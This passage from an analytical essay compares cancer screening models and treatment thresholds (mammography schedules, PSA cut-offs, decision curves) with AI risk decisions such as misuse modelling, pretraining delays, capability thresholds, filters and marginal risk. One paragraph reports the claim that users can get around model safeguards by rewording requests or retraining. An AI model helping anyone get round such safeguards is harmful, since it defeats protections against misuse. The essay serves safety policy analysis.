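5. She dies of whichever cause comes first.
6. The model runs her life again under another schedule and records the difference.

A hypothetical woman in a simulation would die of heart disease at 83 if cancer did not kill her first. At 45 she develops a tumour that a mammogram could detect. Without earlier screening, she would notice a lump at 49 and die of the cancer at 56, so screening from 50 would come too late for her. With mammograms every two years from 40, the one at 46 might miss the tumour, but the one at 48 could find it while it is still curable. She would then live to 83, and the model would count one cancer death averted and 27 life-years gained from starting earlier.

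Another simulated woman develops a slow-growing tumour at 70 that would cause symptoms at 80, but she will die of a stroke at 77. A mammogram finds the tumour at 72, and the model counts this as overdiagnosis. The model can identify her as overdiagnosed, which no doctor could do, because it simulates her life with and without screening. But the result depends on what the model's builders assumed about how fast such tumours grow.

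The teams also disagree about how early detection saves lives. In two of the six models, screening saves lives only by finding cancers at an earlier stage. In three others, it also does so by finding smaller tumours within the same stage. In the sixth, cancers found by screening have a better outlook than other cancers of the same stage.

### The 2009 comparison

Mandelblatt and colleagues ran the six models on 20 schedules for women born in 1960. The teams had built their models independently, but all used the same data on cancer rates, mammogram accuracy, treatment and other causes of death.

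On average, biennial screening kept 81 percent of the reduction in deaths that annual screening achieved, with almost half the false positives. The share ranged from 67 to 99 percent across schedules and models. The researchers' explanation was that slow-growing tumours are much more common than fast-growing ones, and that waiting a second year rarely matters for a slow-growing tumour. Even an annual mammogram probably comes too late for the fastest-growing tumours.

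All six models favoured biennial screening, but the best starting age depended on whether the researchers counted deaths averted or life-years gained. Compared with annual screening from 50 to 69, starting at 40 lowered breast cancer deaths by a further 3 percentage points, and continuing to 79 lowered them by a further 8. About 30 in 1,000 unscreened women die of breast cancer in the models, so these extensions avert roughly 0.9 and 2.4 deaths per 1,000 women. The earlier start gained more life-years, however, with a median estimate of 33 per 1,000 women compared with 24 for the later stop, because women saved in their 40s or 50s have far longer left to live than women saved in their 70s.

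Mandelblatt and colleagues therefore did not recommend a single starting age. They concluded that screening should start at 50 if a programme aims to prevent deaths efficiently, and at 40 if it aims to gain life-years.

### Thirty-six schedules in 2024

Trentham-Dietz, Chapman and colleagues (2024), in *Collaborative Modeling to Compare Different Breast Cancer Screening Strategies*, ran updated versions of the six models for women born in 1980. They compared 36 schedules, which combined three starting ages, two stopping ages, two kinds of mammogram, and annual, biennial or mixed intervals. The table shows median results for 3D mammography per 1,000 women over their lifetimes, compared with no screening, with the range across models in brackets.

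| Schedule | Mammograms | Deaths averted | Life-years gained | False positives | Overdiagnosed cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biennial, 50–74 | 11,208 | 6.7 (5.1–9.2) | 121 | 873 | 12 (4–33) |
| Biennial, 45–74 | 13,299 | 7.5 (5.5–9.8) | 141 | 1,080 | 13 (4–34) |
| Biennial, 40–74 | 16,116 | 8.2 (6.1–10.6) | 165 | 1,376 | 14 (4–37) |
| Annual 40–49, then biennial to 74 | 20,979 | 8.8 (6.6–11.0) | 181 | 1,691 | 21 (4–39) |
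| Annual, 40–74 | 31,273 | 10.3 (8.5–13.1) | 217 | 2,096 | 21 (5–48) |
| Biennial, 45–79 | 15,218 | 8.6 (6.7–12.1) | 153 | 1,176 | 16 (6–41) |
| Biennial, 40–79 | 17,397 | 8.9 (6.9–12.5) | 174 | 1,440 | 17 (6–42) |

False positives can exceed 1,000 per 1,000 women because one woman can have several. The third row is the schedule the Task Force now recommends. The 165 life-years it gains average about 60 days per woman, though nearly all of them go to the roughly eight women whose deaths it averts.

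Starting screening at 40 instead of 50 averted 1.3 more deaths per 1,000 women, but also led to 503 more false positives, 65 more biopsies of healthy tissue and 2 more overdiagnosed cases. (The 1.3 is the median of the six models' differences, so it does not equal 8.2 minus 6.7.) The number of extra deaths averted was between 0.9 and 1.5 in five of the models and 3.2 in the sixth, from Georgetown and Albert Einstein College of Medicine. The models therefore ranged from about 160 to about 550 extra false positives per extra death averted.

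#### Discarding the inefficient schedules

To narrow the list, the researchers looked for "dominated" schedules, meaning those that required more mammograms and achieved less than some alternative. One mixed schedule runs annually from 45 to 54 and then biennially to 74, which is close to the American Cancer Society's advice except that the society sets no fixed stopping age. It requires 18,072 mammograms per 1,000 women and gains 161 life-years. Biennial screening from 40 to 74 requires about 2,000 fewer mammograms and gains 165 life-years. On these median figures, the mixed schedule is dominated if only mammograms and life-years are considered.

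The researchers plotted each schedule's benefit against its number of mammograms, separately for each model. They drew a line, called the efficiency frontier, through the schedules that gained the most per extra mammogram. In 2009 a schedule had to be dominated in at least five of the six models to count as dominated overall. The 2024 analysis also kept "near-efficient" schedules lying just below the line.

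The plots measure the burden of screening only by the number of mammograms, which leaves out harms such as false positives and overdiagnosis. The mixed schedule above has slightly fewer false positives than the biennial schedule that ranks above it, though it has more overdiagnosis. A woman who dreads a false alarm might reasonably prefer the mixed schedule.

The schedule the Task Force chose, biennial screening from 40 to 74, is on the frontier only when the comparison is limited to schedules that stop at 74. As the table shows, biennial screening from 45 to 79 averts more deaths with fewer mammograms and false positives, although it gains fewer life-years.

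The frontier also doesn't show which schedule on it to choose. MDedge reports on a study that used CISNET estimates to argue for annual screening from age 40, on the grounds that the goal is to avert the most deaths. Its model predicted 44,671 breast cancer deaths among American women born in 1960 with annual screening and 56,887 with biennial screening. Someone who gives more weight to false positives can accept those figures and still prefer biennial screening.

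### When quality of life changes the sign

Life-year counts do not reflect quality of life. Researchers can correct for this by using quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs), which count a year in full health as 1 and a year with a lasting side effect as less than 1.

In 2012 Heijnsdijk and colleagues did this for PSA testing, with a model based on the European trial. For every 1,000 men followed for life, they predicted that annual tests from 55 to 69 would prevent nine deaths from prostate cancer and gain 73 life-years. Side effects cut the gain to 56 QALYs, as NEJM Clinician reports. The least favourable estimates of the side effects gave a loss of 21 QALYs, so the average man would be better off without the test. The most favourable gave a gain of 97, which is more than 73 because screening also spares some men the suffering of advanced cancer.

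The weight given to years lived with a side effect can determine whether screening does more good than harm. Suppose screening gains 73 life-years but leaves 20 men with a side effect for 15 years each, 300 years in all. If the men rate each of those years at 0.95, where 1 is full health, they lose 15 quality-adjusted life-years (QALYs) and the programme has a net gain of 58. If they rate each year at 0.70, they lose 90 QALYs and the programme has a net loss of 17. The break-even weight is about 0.76.

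Longer trial follow-up can't settle which weight is right, because men differ in how much they mind incontinence or impotence. This variation supports the 2018 C grade, which left the choice to each man. The weights also matter for the stopping age. When Heijnsdijk and colleagues extended screening to age 74 in their model, life-years gained rose from 73 to 82 but QALYs gained stayed at 56, so the side effects cancelled out the entire extra benefit.

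Models can also estimate the separate effects of changes that doctors would introduce together, whereas a trial of the whole package would measure only the combined effect. *Comparing the effectiveness of prostate cancer screening protocols* simulates the European trial's protocol alongside a newer one that adds an MRI scan before biopsy, a risk calculator, and screening intervals that depend on the PSA level. In the simulation, the scan reduced biopsies by 64 percent and overdiagnosis by 6 percent. The flexible intervals accounted for most of a 21 percent fall in PSA tests.

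### The dispute over the 2024 change

No new trial of mammography for women in their 40s appeared between 2016, when the US Preventive Services Task Force (USPSTF) graded screening at that age C, and 2024, when it raised the grade to B. The National Breast Cancer Coalition's *There Is No New Evidence behind USPSTF Draft Changes to Mammography Screening* (2023) calculated that the modelled benefit of starting at 40 had grown by only 0.3 deaths averted per 1,000 women. The difference between the lowest and highest estimates from the six models was much larger.

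Trentham-Dietz and colleagues attributed their more favourable results to new inputs. Breast cancer had become more common among women in their 40s. The models now assumed that women received the treatment doctors actually give instead of the best available, and earlier detection made up for part of this shortfall in treatment. The newer mammograms also produced fewer false positives.

In a formal dissent, *The New USPSTF Mammography Recommendations*, Woloshin, Jørgensen and colleagues warned that "estimated effects can be extremely sensitive to modeling assumptions" (quoted in *JHU's Welch and Mammography Risk Modeling*, 2023). According to The Hospitalist (2023), Woloshin objected that the models assume mammography cuts breast cancer deaths by about 25 percent. Pooled trials show a reduction of about 16 percent, or 13 percent in the trials least prone to bias.

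That comparison is partly unfair because a trial measures the effect of inviting women to screening, whether or not they attend, while the models assume that every woman attends every mammogram. The models should therefore produce a larger effect. If 70 percent of invited women attend, and the others are at similar risk, a 16 percent reduction among everyone invited means a reduction of about 23 percent among those who attend. But as the coalition pointed out, real women will skip some mammograms, so a real programme will have less benefit than the models predict.

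The dissenters' own estimate is more damaging, because the benefit looks small even on generous terms. They calculated that mammograms every two years lower a woman's risk of dying from breast cancer over ten years in her 40s from 0.31 to 0.23 percent. They seem to have accepted the models' assumption, since this is a reduction of about a quarter, but it still means fewer than one death averted per 1,000 women. Over the same ten years, about 36 percent of the women would have a false alarm, and almost 7 percent would have one that led to a biopsy.

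Jørgensen's essay raises the objection that breast cancers grow faster in younger women, so mammograms at fixed intervals catch fewer of them in time. Cancers that cause symptoms at a late stage were often aggressive from the start, and finding them slightly sooner may not help. Models that assume earlier detection always improves a woman's outlook could therefore overstate the benefit of screening for these tumours. Jørgensen also notes that draft advice from Canada's equivalent panel in 2024 did not recommend screening women in their 40s.

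Kerlikowske, who co-wrote the 2024 modelling analysis, joined two colleagues in calling the new recommendation "surprising" given the lack of new trial data, according to The Hospitalist.

The Task Force replied in its final statement that it uses models to complement trials, and only where trials have already shown that a service works. For women aged 39 to 49, the pooled trials found 12 percent fewer breast cancer deaths, with a confidence interval from 27 percent fewer to no difference. It added that the rise in cancer rates and the modelling now pointed to a larger benefit.

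This is a good answer to the charge that models had replaced evidence that mammography works, but a weaker defence of the new grade, because the panel relied on the models and the cancer rates to conclude that the net benefit was larger. The coalition suspected that screening had largely caused the rise in cancer rates, since more than 60 percent of women in their 40s already had regular mammograms. The modellers try to remove the effect of mammography from the rates they use, but that correction is also an estimate.

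The Task Force did not always follow the models. The models predicted that continuing biennial screening from 74 to 79 would avert 0.8 more deaths per 1,000 women for about 1,300 more mammograms, while starting at 40 instead of 50 would avert 1.3 more for about 4,900. Extending screening to 79 therefore looks more than twice as efficient per mammogram, but the Task Force declined to recommend it. Mangione, a Task Force member, told KFF Health News (2023) that one observational study had shown no benefit at those ages. In effect, the Task Force trusted the models only to compare schedules within the ages that trials had covered. That limit is sensible but hard to apply to AI, because no trial has shown that any safeguard prevents severe harm.

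### Models of AI misuse

A developer choosing between a stricter filter, a restricted release and a delay could use the same kind of comparison. Researchers have begun to build models that might support one, mostly for cyberattacks. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) works in stages:

1. Choose a set of attack scenarios.
2. Estimate the risk from each without AI, breaking the attack into steps with MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue of hackers' techniques.
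3. Choose measurable indicators of what AI can do, here scores on two benchmarks of hacking tasks, Cybench and BountyBench.
4. Estimate how a given score would change each factor in the scenario.
5. Link the factors in a Bayesian network, a structure that records how the probability of one event depends on others, and sample from it many times to obtain a range of outcomes.

As an invented example, suppose 100 criminal groups each attempt 10 attacks a year, 5 percent succeed, and each success costs the victim $1 million. The yearly loss is $50 million. Experts then judge that a new model would raise attempts to 15 per group and the success rate to 8 percent. The yearly loss would rise to $120 million, so the model would add $70 million.

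Incident records could supply at least rough values for the first set of numbers, but not the 15 or the 8 percent, because nobody has data linking a benchmark score to the success of real criminals. The fourth stage, which a developer most needs to know about, therefore has to rely on judgement. The researchers collected estimates from people and language models and compared them. A companion paper, *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025), cites earlier work on eliciting expert judgement about critical infrastructure, where data are similarly scarce.

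Errors in these judgements multiply. If four factors could each independently be wrong by up to threefold in either direction, their product could be wrong by about ninefold either way. If the same optimism or pessimism affects all four, it could be wrong by 81-fold. A sampling procedure that treats correlated errors as independent will produce a range that is much too narrow.

The CISNET models' estimates of overdiagnosis also span about ninefold, even with decades of trials and cancer records to draw on. A model of biological misuse would have less data than models of cancer screening or cyberattacks. Cyberattacks happen every day, but serious biological attacks are so rare that even estimates of the baseline risk without AI would rest largely on judgement.

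### What a six-week delay achieves

The closest AI equivalent to a comparison of screening schedules concerns the pace of development. Lifland used the AI Futures Project's model to produce median estimates of how long several measures, including the pretraining delay that Anthropic announced in November 2026, would postpone future capabilities.

| Measure | Milestone | Estimated postponement |
|---|---|---|
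| Six-week delay to one pretraining run | Dangerous capabilities | 2–3 days |
| 14-day wait before using each new model for AI research | Full automation of AI research | About 2 weeks |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | About 4 weeks |
| 60–90-day wait | Full automation of AI research | About 2 months |
| The same | Automation of nearly all white-collar work | 3.5–5 months |

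The six-week delay achieves so little in the simulation because research continues during it. The waiting periods apply to every new AI model, so their effects accumulate. Their estimated effects assume that developers follow the rule throughout the period of rapid progress. The estimate for the longest waiting period also makes the generous assumption that the rule begins in January 2027 and covers every incremental improvement.

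Comparing options on a common scale is useful, and it suggests that the 14-day experiment could matter more than the more publicized delay. But these are one group's estimates from one model. Lifland describes the waiting-period figures as highly uncertain medians of wide distributions, and thinks the model slightly understates the effect of the pretraining delay.

Counting only the days postponed is also incomplete because it leaves out what the alignment and security work planned for the six weeks achieves, as well as the downsides of waiting. A CISNET table that reported only the average delay in deaths would be of similarly limited use to a panel.

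### When six models share the same guesses

Running several models shows whether a conclusion depends on how one team built its model. In six models with different assumptions about how tumours grow and how treatment works, biennial screening kept most of the benefit of annual screening. The result held again in 2024, when modelled biennial screening from age 40 to 74 averted 80 percent as many deaths as annual screening.

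Agreement between models means much less when they share an input. For biennial screening from 40 to 74, the six estimates of false positives ranged only from 1,354 to 1,384 per 1,000 women, because every team took its false positive rates from the same registry. The ninefold spread in overdiagnosis arose because each team had to make its own assumptions about tumours that nobody can observe. If the registry's figures were wrong, all six false positive estimates would be wrong too, but they would still agree closely.

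Averaging many estimates does little to remove an error they share. Suppose n estimates are equally reliable and the errors of any two have correlation r. Their average is as accurate as the average of n ÷ (1 + (n − 1)r) independent estimates. With r at 0.5, six estimates are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and 241 are equivalent to just under 2. Adding more estimates never raises that number above 2.

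The larger number comes from *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026), which asked 241 language models for that probability. Their average answer was 10.2 percent, and the middle 90 percent of answers fell between 3.5 and 15.8 percent, closer agreement than human experts showed. Newer models agreed more closely than older ones, with a standard deviation of 3.4 percentage points for models released since March 2026 and 5.5 for earlier models.

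The language models most likely agree because they learned from much the same text, so it would be a mistake to treat their agreement as 241 separate opinions. When a misuse model uses language models as estimators, a tight cluster of answers could make a cyber risk estimate look precise when it mostly reflects what people have already written about the subject.

To reduce what their models share, several teams could build misuse models with different structures, as the CISNET teams did, and obtain their expert estimates separately. The CISNET teams had less need for separate estimates because they had data from registries and trials. The experts who supply the estimates also need testing. There was some reason to trust CISNET's models because they reproduced actual trends in breast cancer deaths, although some teams had used those trends to tune them. For AI, the 2026 laboratory trial of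 novices provided a similar test. Even if many experts had agreed on the forecasters' figure for people with AI models, a misuse model that used it would have estimated a success rate for novices about five times too high.

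## Choosing the cut-off

A doctor who suspects a disease but can't confirm it has to decide how likely the disease must be to justify treatment. Trials and simulation models can estimate the outcomes of each choice, but the decision also depends on how bad each kind of mistake is. Two doctors, Pauker and Kassirer, combined these considerations in a short formula. It applies equally to a biopsy, a misuse filter or a pause, though it gives troubling answers when one mistake is thousands of times worse than the other.

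### The treatment threshold

Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, derive the formula from the values of four possible outcomes:

| | Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|---|
| Treat | U1 | U2 |
| Don't treat | U3 | U4 |

The benefit of treating a patient who has the disease is B = U1 − U3. The harm of treating one who doesn't is H = U4 − U2. If the probability of disease is p, treatment has an expected value of pU1 + (1 − p)U2, and no treatment has an expected value of pU3 + (1 − p)U4. Treatment is therefore better when pB is greater than (1 − p)H, which is the same as

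p > H ÷ (H + B)

If treatment does nine times as much good to a sick patient as it does harm to a healthy one, the cut-off for treating is a 1 ÷ (1 + 9), or 10 percent, probability of disease. *Piloting a new method to estimate action thresholds in medicine* points out that doctors treat suspected malaria at a low probability because it can kill quickly, but want near certainty before giving chemotherapy for a suspicious spot on the lung.

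B measures how much good the treatment does, not how bad the disease is. *A simple, step-by-step guide to interpreting decision curve analysis* (Vickers, van Calster and Steyerberg, 2019) gives the example of a drug that reduces the risk of a heart attack by a tenth but has a 1 percent chance of causing an equally serious side effect. The drug is worth taking only if the patient's risk of a heart attack is above 10 percent. If it reduced the risk by a fifth, the cut-off would fall to 5 percent. Similarly, the less harm a safeguard prevents, the more likely the danger must be to justify it.

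### Net benefit

Vickers and Elkin's *Decision curve analysis* (2006) introduced a way to judge a whole test by the same reasoning. For n people tested and a cut-off probability p,

net benefit = (true positives ÷ n) − (false positives ÷ n) × p ÷ (1 − p)

The last fraction is the odds at the cut-off. At a cut-off of 10 percent the odds are 1 to 9, so each needless biopsy offsets a ninth of the benefit of finding one cancer. A doctor who uses this cut-off accepts up to nine needless biopsies for each cancer found.

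Vickers and colleagues imagine a second test for men with a raised PSA, of whom 10 percent have a high-grade cancer. The test has a sensitivity of 40 percent and a specificity of 90 percent. Among 100 men it finds 4 of the 10 cancers and wrongly flags 9 of the other 90 men. The table applies the formula to this example and gives net benefit in cancers found per 100 men.

| Cut-off | Needless biopsies accepted per cancer | Net benefit of biopsy only after a positive second test | Net benefit of biopsy for everyone |
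|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 3.5 | 5.3 |
| 10% | 9 | 3.0 | 0 |
| 20% | 4 | 1.8 | −12.5 |

A man who would accept 19 needless biopsies to find one cancer should skip the second test and have the biopsy, but one who would accept only nine should have the test first. The test is equally accurate in every row, so accuracy alone can't show whether it is worth using. Vickers and colleagues add that a predicted risk of 40 percent can't guide a decision if nobody knows whether that is high or low. Many AI benchmark scores can't guide decisions for the same reason.

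### Moving the PSA cut-off

According to *Beyond PSA*, doctors agreed in the 1990s on a PSA cut-off of 4 nanograms per millilitre to balance sensitivity and specificity. The Finnish part of the European trial shows what a lower cut-off would do. The table uses first-round counts from *Sojourn-time-corrected receiver operating characteristic curve (ROC) for prostate specific antigen (PSA) test*, covering 20,687 men. Of these, 713 had a cancer that screening found or that came to light before the next round.

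| Cut-off | Men flagged | Cancers among them | False positives | Cancers missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4.0 | 1,733 | 615 | 1,118 | 98 |
| 3.0 | 2,797 | 673 | 2,124 | 40 |

Lowering the cut-off to 3.0 catches 58 more cancers but adds 1,006 false positives, about 17 for each extra cancer. Of the men flagged only because of the lower cut-off, 5.5 percent have cancer, compared with 24 percent of all men flagged at 3.0. A doctor who would accept at most nine needless biopsies per cancer should therefore not send those extra men straight to biopsy, even though the 24 percent average would seem to justify it. Another analysis of the Finnish data, *Specificity of serum prostate-specific antigen determination*, puts the rise in false positives at more than a third, but in these counts they nearly double.

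The counts also leave out cancers that nobody looked for. In an American prevention trial, doctors took biopsies from men whatever their PSA level. About 15 percent of those below 4.0 had cancer, and no level was low enough to rule it out, according to *Kallikreins as Biomarkers for Prostate Cancer*. Some doctors have proposed a cut-off of 2.5 for this reason. If every such cancer counts as a case, the sensitivity of the 4.0 cut-off falls from the Finnish figure of 86 percent to 21 percent, according to a pooled estimate quoted in *Detection and Diagnostic Overall Accuracy Measures of Medical Tests*. But finding those extra cancers would mostly add to overdiagnosis.

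The American Cancer Society (2026) now uses a cut-off of 3.0 for men aged 45 to 69 and 6.5 for men aged 70 to 74. The formula supports a higher cut-off for older men, who have fewer years to gain from treatment. The prostate also tends to grow with age, so the same reading is weaker evidence of cancer at 72 than at 52.

### Several mild responses instead of one drastic one

If a raised PSA leads straight to a biopsy, and any cancer straight to surgery, a needless response does a lot of harm, so the cut-off has to be high. *The Threshold Approach to Clinical Decision Making* (Pauker and Kassirer, 1980) describes a less drastic arrangement with two cut-offs. The doctor does nothing below the lower cut-off, treats immediately above the upper one, and runs another test in between.

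American urologists now use a longer version of this sequence. Under the guideline *Early Detection of Prostate Cancer* (Wei, Barocas and colleagues, 2023, amended in 2026), doctors should repeat a newly raised PSA test before doing anything else. They may then use a risk calculator and an MRI scan, and can put off the biopsy if the risk looks low enough. If a biopsy finds a low-risk cancer, they can monitor it instead of treating it. But if a PSA level is above 50 with no other explanation, they may sometimes treat without a biopsy.

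The evidence for these steps has improved. The American Urological Association's *Guideline Amendment Summary* (2026) raised its rating of the evidence for MRI before a first biopsy from B to A. In the simulation described earlier, the scan reduced biopsies by 64 percent.

A needless blood test or scan does little harm, so the cut-off for ordering one can be much lower than the cut-off for surgery. The Finnish trial's extra 1,006 false positives would be easier to accept if most of those men had only a second blood test. In 2010 the American Cancer Society advised most men to decide about PSA testing with their doctor. In November 2026 it recommended a test every two years for men of average risk aged 50 to 69, citing stronger evidence of benefit and the growing use of steps that reduce needless biopsies and treatment.

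Each extra step can wrongly clear a man who has a dangerous cancer. If three steps in a row each catch 90 percent of such cancers, and their errors are independent, only 73 percent will reach treatment.

### Judgement in place of a formula

The USPSTF publishes its estimates of benefits and harms but combines them by judgement, without a published formula. In 2018 it wrote that whether PSA testing has even a small net benefit for a man depends on how he weighs the benefits and harms.

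The Task Force's consistency is hard to check because it hasn't said publicly whether it has a limit on overdiagnosis. In the 2024 models, mammograms every two years from age 40 to 74 led to about 1.7 overdiagnosed cancers for each death averted, and the Task Force gave that schedule a B grade. PSA testing has a C grade, and even in the European trial's final analysis it led to 12 extra diagnoses for each death prevented. The Task Force may have a limit in mind somewhere between those two ratios, or it may regard the harms as too different to compare.

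Panels have good reasons to avoid a formula. *From pre-test and post-test probabilities to medical decision making* says the main weakness of Pauker and Kassirer's method is that it requires users to put a value on every cost and benefit in advance. According to Djulbegovic and colleagues, doctors have rarely used the method because its cut-offs seemed implausibly far from those they apply in practice. But a panel that relies on judgement still has a cut-off, and outsiders have to infer it from the panel's decisions.

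AI developers can't easily copy the Task Force's practice of leaving out financial cost. Insurers and patients can consider the cost of a mammogram separately, but for a misuse filter, the computing it uses and the customers it turns away make up most of H. A developer that ignored them would set H close to zero and apply every safeguard to every model.

### Measurement error near a cut-off

Suppose a model is dangerous if its true score on some test is at least 60, and measured scores vary around the true score in a bell curve with a standard deviation of 5 points. If a developer knows nothing else about a model that measures 60, its true score is equally likely to be above or below the danger level. The developer should set the cut-off at 60 only if acting on a safe model is as bad as failing to act on a dangerous one.

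| How much worse a miss is than a needless trigger | Cut-off probability | Score at which to act |
|---|---|---|
| Equally bad | 50% | 60 |
| 9 times | 10% | 53.6 |
| 99 times | 1% | 48.4 |
| 9,999 times | 0.01% | 41.4 |

When a miss is worse than needless action, measurement error is a reason to act earlier. An estimate just below a threshold, like the 1.97 that METR calculated against Anthropic's threshold of 2, should then count as a trigger. When needless action is worse, measurement error is a reason to act later. For example, if needless action is nine times worse than a miss, the developer should wait for a score of 66.4.

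More precise tests narrow the margin. Halving the error raises the score in the second row from 53.6 to 56.8, so fewer harmless models trigger safeguards. The last row is the least reliable, because real errors rarely follow a bell curve that far out. Errors in AI tests also tend to make scores too low.

Repeating a PSA test after a raised result removes some false positives but can't find a cancer that the first test missed. Developers who worry more about missing a capability than about false positives should instead retest models that score just below the cut-off.

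Raman, Madkour and colleagues (2025) describe two rules for uplift trials in *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence*, a report from the University of California, Berkeley. Under the first, a developer checks whether the average estimate of uplift is below the threshold. Under the second, the developer checks the upper end of the confidence interval instead. They recommend a larger study if the interval includes the threshold.

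In the 2026 laboratory trial of novices, success rates rose by an estimated factor of 1.4, with a plausible range of 0.7 to 2.6. If the threshold were a doubling, the models would pass under the first rule and fail under the second. With the bell curve above, requiring the upper end of a 95 percent interval to be below the threshold allows about a 2.5 percent chance that the true value is above it. That is the right cut-off if a miss is 39 times worse than a needless trigger. Choosing a rule therefore involves a value judgement, which developers should make openly.

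Anthropic's first policy required a sixfold buffer between current models and a capability threshold. Anthropic dropped the number in October 2024, saying that the science of evaluations was too immature to show how large the buffer should be. It instead required a case that each model was "sufficiently far" from the threshold. The number may well have been arbitrary, but not knowing how large a buffer should be is a reason to make it larger. Outsiders also can't check a buffer described only in words.

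### When a miss is 10,000 times worse

If failing to stop a severe harm is 10,000 times worse than a needless trigger, the formula gives a cut-off of 1 ÷ 10,001, or about 0.01 percent. Almost no test could clear a model at that level. Suppose experts think a new model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and they use a test that catches 95 percent of dangerous models and clears 90 percent of safe ones. Most tests do worse. After a clear result, the model still has a 0.29 percent chance of being dangerous, 29 times the cut-off. To bring that chance below the cut-off, the test would have to miss no more than about one dangerous model in 600. Nobody could verify such a low rate from the handful of frontier models that exist.

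Nearly every model would therefore trigger the safeguard whatever its test result, so the developer could save money by not testing. Critics can reasonably ask why anyone should analyze the tradeoff if the size of the catastrophe determines the answer in advance.

Part of the problem comes from confusing the chance that a model has a dangerous ability, which is p in the example, with the chance that the ability leads to harm. Djulbegovic and colleagues warn against counting the chance of a bad outcome in both p and B, but leaving it out of both is also a mistake. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) point out in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* that an ability may never lead to harm, for example because attackers lack access to the model or society has strengthened its defences. They think developers have mostly considered whether an ability could cause large-scale harm, not how likely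 it is to do so.

Suppose an unprotected model with the ability has a 1 in 100 chance of leading to the severe harm, and a filter would prevent half of that risk. The filter's expected benefit is then about 50 times the harm of a needless filter, rather than 10,000 times, and the cut-off rises to 2 percent. The test result of 0.29 percent would be low enough. But the difficulty would return if the severe harm were a million times worse than a needless filter, because the cut-off would fall back to 0.02 percent.

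#### Graded responses

A very low cut-off is absurd only if the response is drastic. Suppose the severe harm would be a loss of 10,000 units. A filter causes a loss of 1 unit and prevents half of the harm, while a pause causes a loss of 1,000 units and prevents 95 percent of it. The filter is worthwhile if the chance of the harm when the developer does nothing is above 0.02 percent. The pause is worthwhile above about 10.5 percent, compared with doing nothing. If the filter is already in place, the pause prevents only another 4,500 units of harm and causes another 999 units of loss, so its cut-off rises to about 22 percent.

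So developers should compare each response with the next mildest one. On these figures, nearly every frontier model would need a filter and few would need a pause. This is sensible because Anthropic's newer filters increase computing by only about 1 percent.

The weakness of this approach is that mild safeguards may not work. Raman and colleagues argued in 2025 that users could trivially get around virtually all safeguards on a model's behaviour by wording requests cleverly or retraining the model. They therefore want some thresholds set without regard to safeguards. Filters have improved since then, but they can't protect a model once its developer has published the weights. Monitoring a prostate cancer works because the doctor can still operate later, whereas a developer can't recall published weights. Before publishing them, the developer has to apply the cut-off for the most drastic response,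 because no milder response will be available afterwards.

#### Absolute limits on risk

Aviation and nuclear regulators set limits on risk that don't depend on comparing costs and benefits afresh for each decision. Koessler and colleagues propose that AI companies and regulators do the same. They cite an American aviation rule that failures that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should happen at most once in a billion flight-hours. In the British nuclear industry, a risk of death to a member of the public is unacceptable above 1 in 10,000 per plant per year and "broadly acceptable" below 1 in a million.

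By these standards, 0.01 percent is not unusual. It equals the upper British limit, which applies to the death of a single person rather than a catastrophe. The comparison is loose because the nuclear figure is a yearly risk with safety measures in place, but it shows that people already expect other dangerous industries to keep the probability of harm very low.

The best argument for fixed limits is that once companies know how large a risk is, they have strong incentives to decide that it is acceptable. A limit set in advance makes this harder. Limits in common units, such as expected deaths, would also show whether a company is treating cyberattacks more strictly than biological weapons for no good reason.

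The main argument against risk limits is that nobody can estimate AI risks well enough. Airlines fly enough hours to provide good statistics on accidents, but AI developers have little data on severe incidents. A strict limit also gives companies a reason to produce low estimates, which are hard to disprove when the risks are so uncertain. Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk limits mainly to help set capability thresholds. A company would choose an acceptable risk, model how an ability could lead to harm, and work out the level of ability at which the risk becomes too high. Even then, they think the limit should inform the decision rather than determine it.

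Absolute limits still involve tradeoffs, because somebody has to choose the number. Regulators have chosen it by looking at risks people already accept, copying other industries or comparing costs with benefits. Many have settled on a limit of 1 in a million per year for an individual's risk of death, but they disagree widely about accidents that kill many people at once. For an accident with 1,000 deaths, the yearly probability that regulators accept ranges from 1 in a million for transporting dangerous substances in Britain to 1 in 100 billion for fixed installations and tunnels in Switzerland.

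The Berkeley report accepts that the evidence is poor and recommends "good, not perfect" thresholds that err on the side of safety. For chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, it suggests a threshold about halfway to the ability of a human expert. This is a workable way to build in a margin without estimating the probability of a catastrophe. The report's definition of a "substantial" increase in risk is weaker. Raman and colleagues count anything greater than detectable, but what researchers can detect depends on the size of their study. A trial as small as the 2026 laboratory one could easily miss a large increase, and even a trivial increase could count as substantial in a trial with 100,000 people.

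#### Marginal risk

A developer can also object that B is overstated if it ignores attackers' alternatives. If half of the attackers blocked by a filter would succeed with a rival's model instead, the filter prevents only half the harm it appears to, and its cut-off roughly doubles. Koessler and colleagues agree that limits should usually apply to the increase in risk when AI adds to an existing danger such as cyberattacks. They want the increase stated in absolute terms, because 5 percent more deaths from heart attacks is far worse than 5 percent more from shark attacks.

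Marginal risk becomes misleading when every developer uses it. Suppose five developers offer equally dangerous models without filters, and any one model is enough for an attacker. A filter on one model prevents nothing, so each developer can truthfully report zero marginal risk, even though filters on all five would prevent the whole harm. Koessler and colleagues worry that each company could behave recklessly partly because it expects the others to.

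The baseline can also rise gradually. Raman and colleagues call this a "slippery slope", especially for models with published weights, because these remain available permanently. If regulators allow each release to add 10 percent to the existing risk, and each one does, the risk will be 2.6 times as high after ten releases and 6.7 times as high after twenty, even though every release followed the rule.

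Anthropic tries to limit the problem by requiring its Risk Reports to cover absolute risk as well. If the risk from the whole industry is high and the company relies partly on marginal risk to justify going ahead, it must explain how its models and safeguards compare with competitors'. It must also describe what it has done to warn the public and encourage regulation. These requirements are useful, but Anthropic defines the marginal-risk argument in terms of "the risks unavoidably posed by other AI systems". Anthropic may be unable to prevent the risk a rival poses, but the rival could prevent it, as could a government that regulated both companies.

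#### Who bears the risk and who agreed to it

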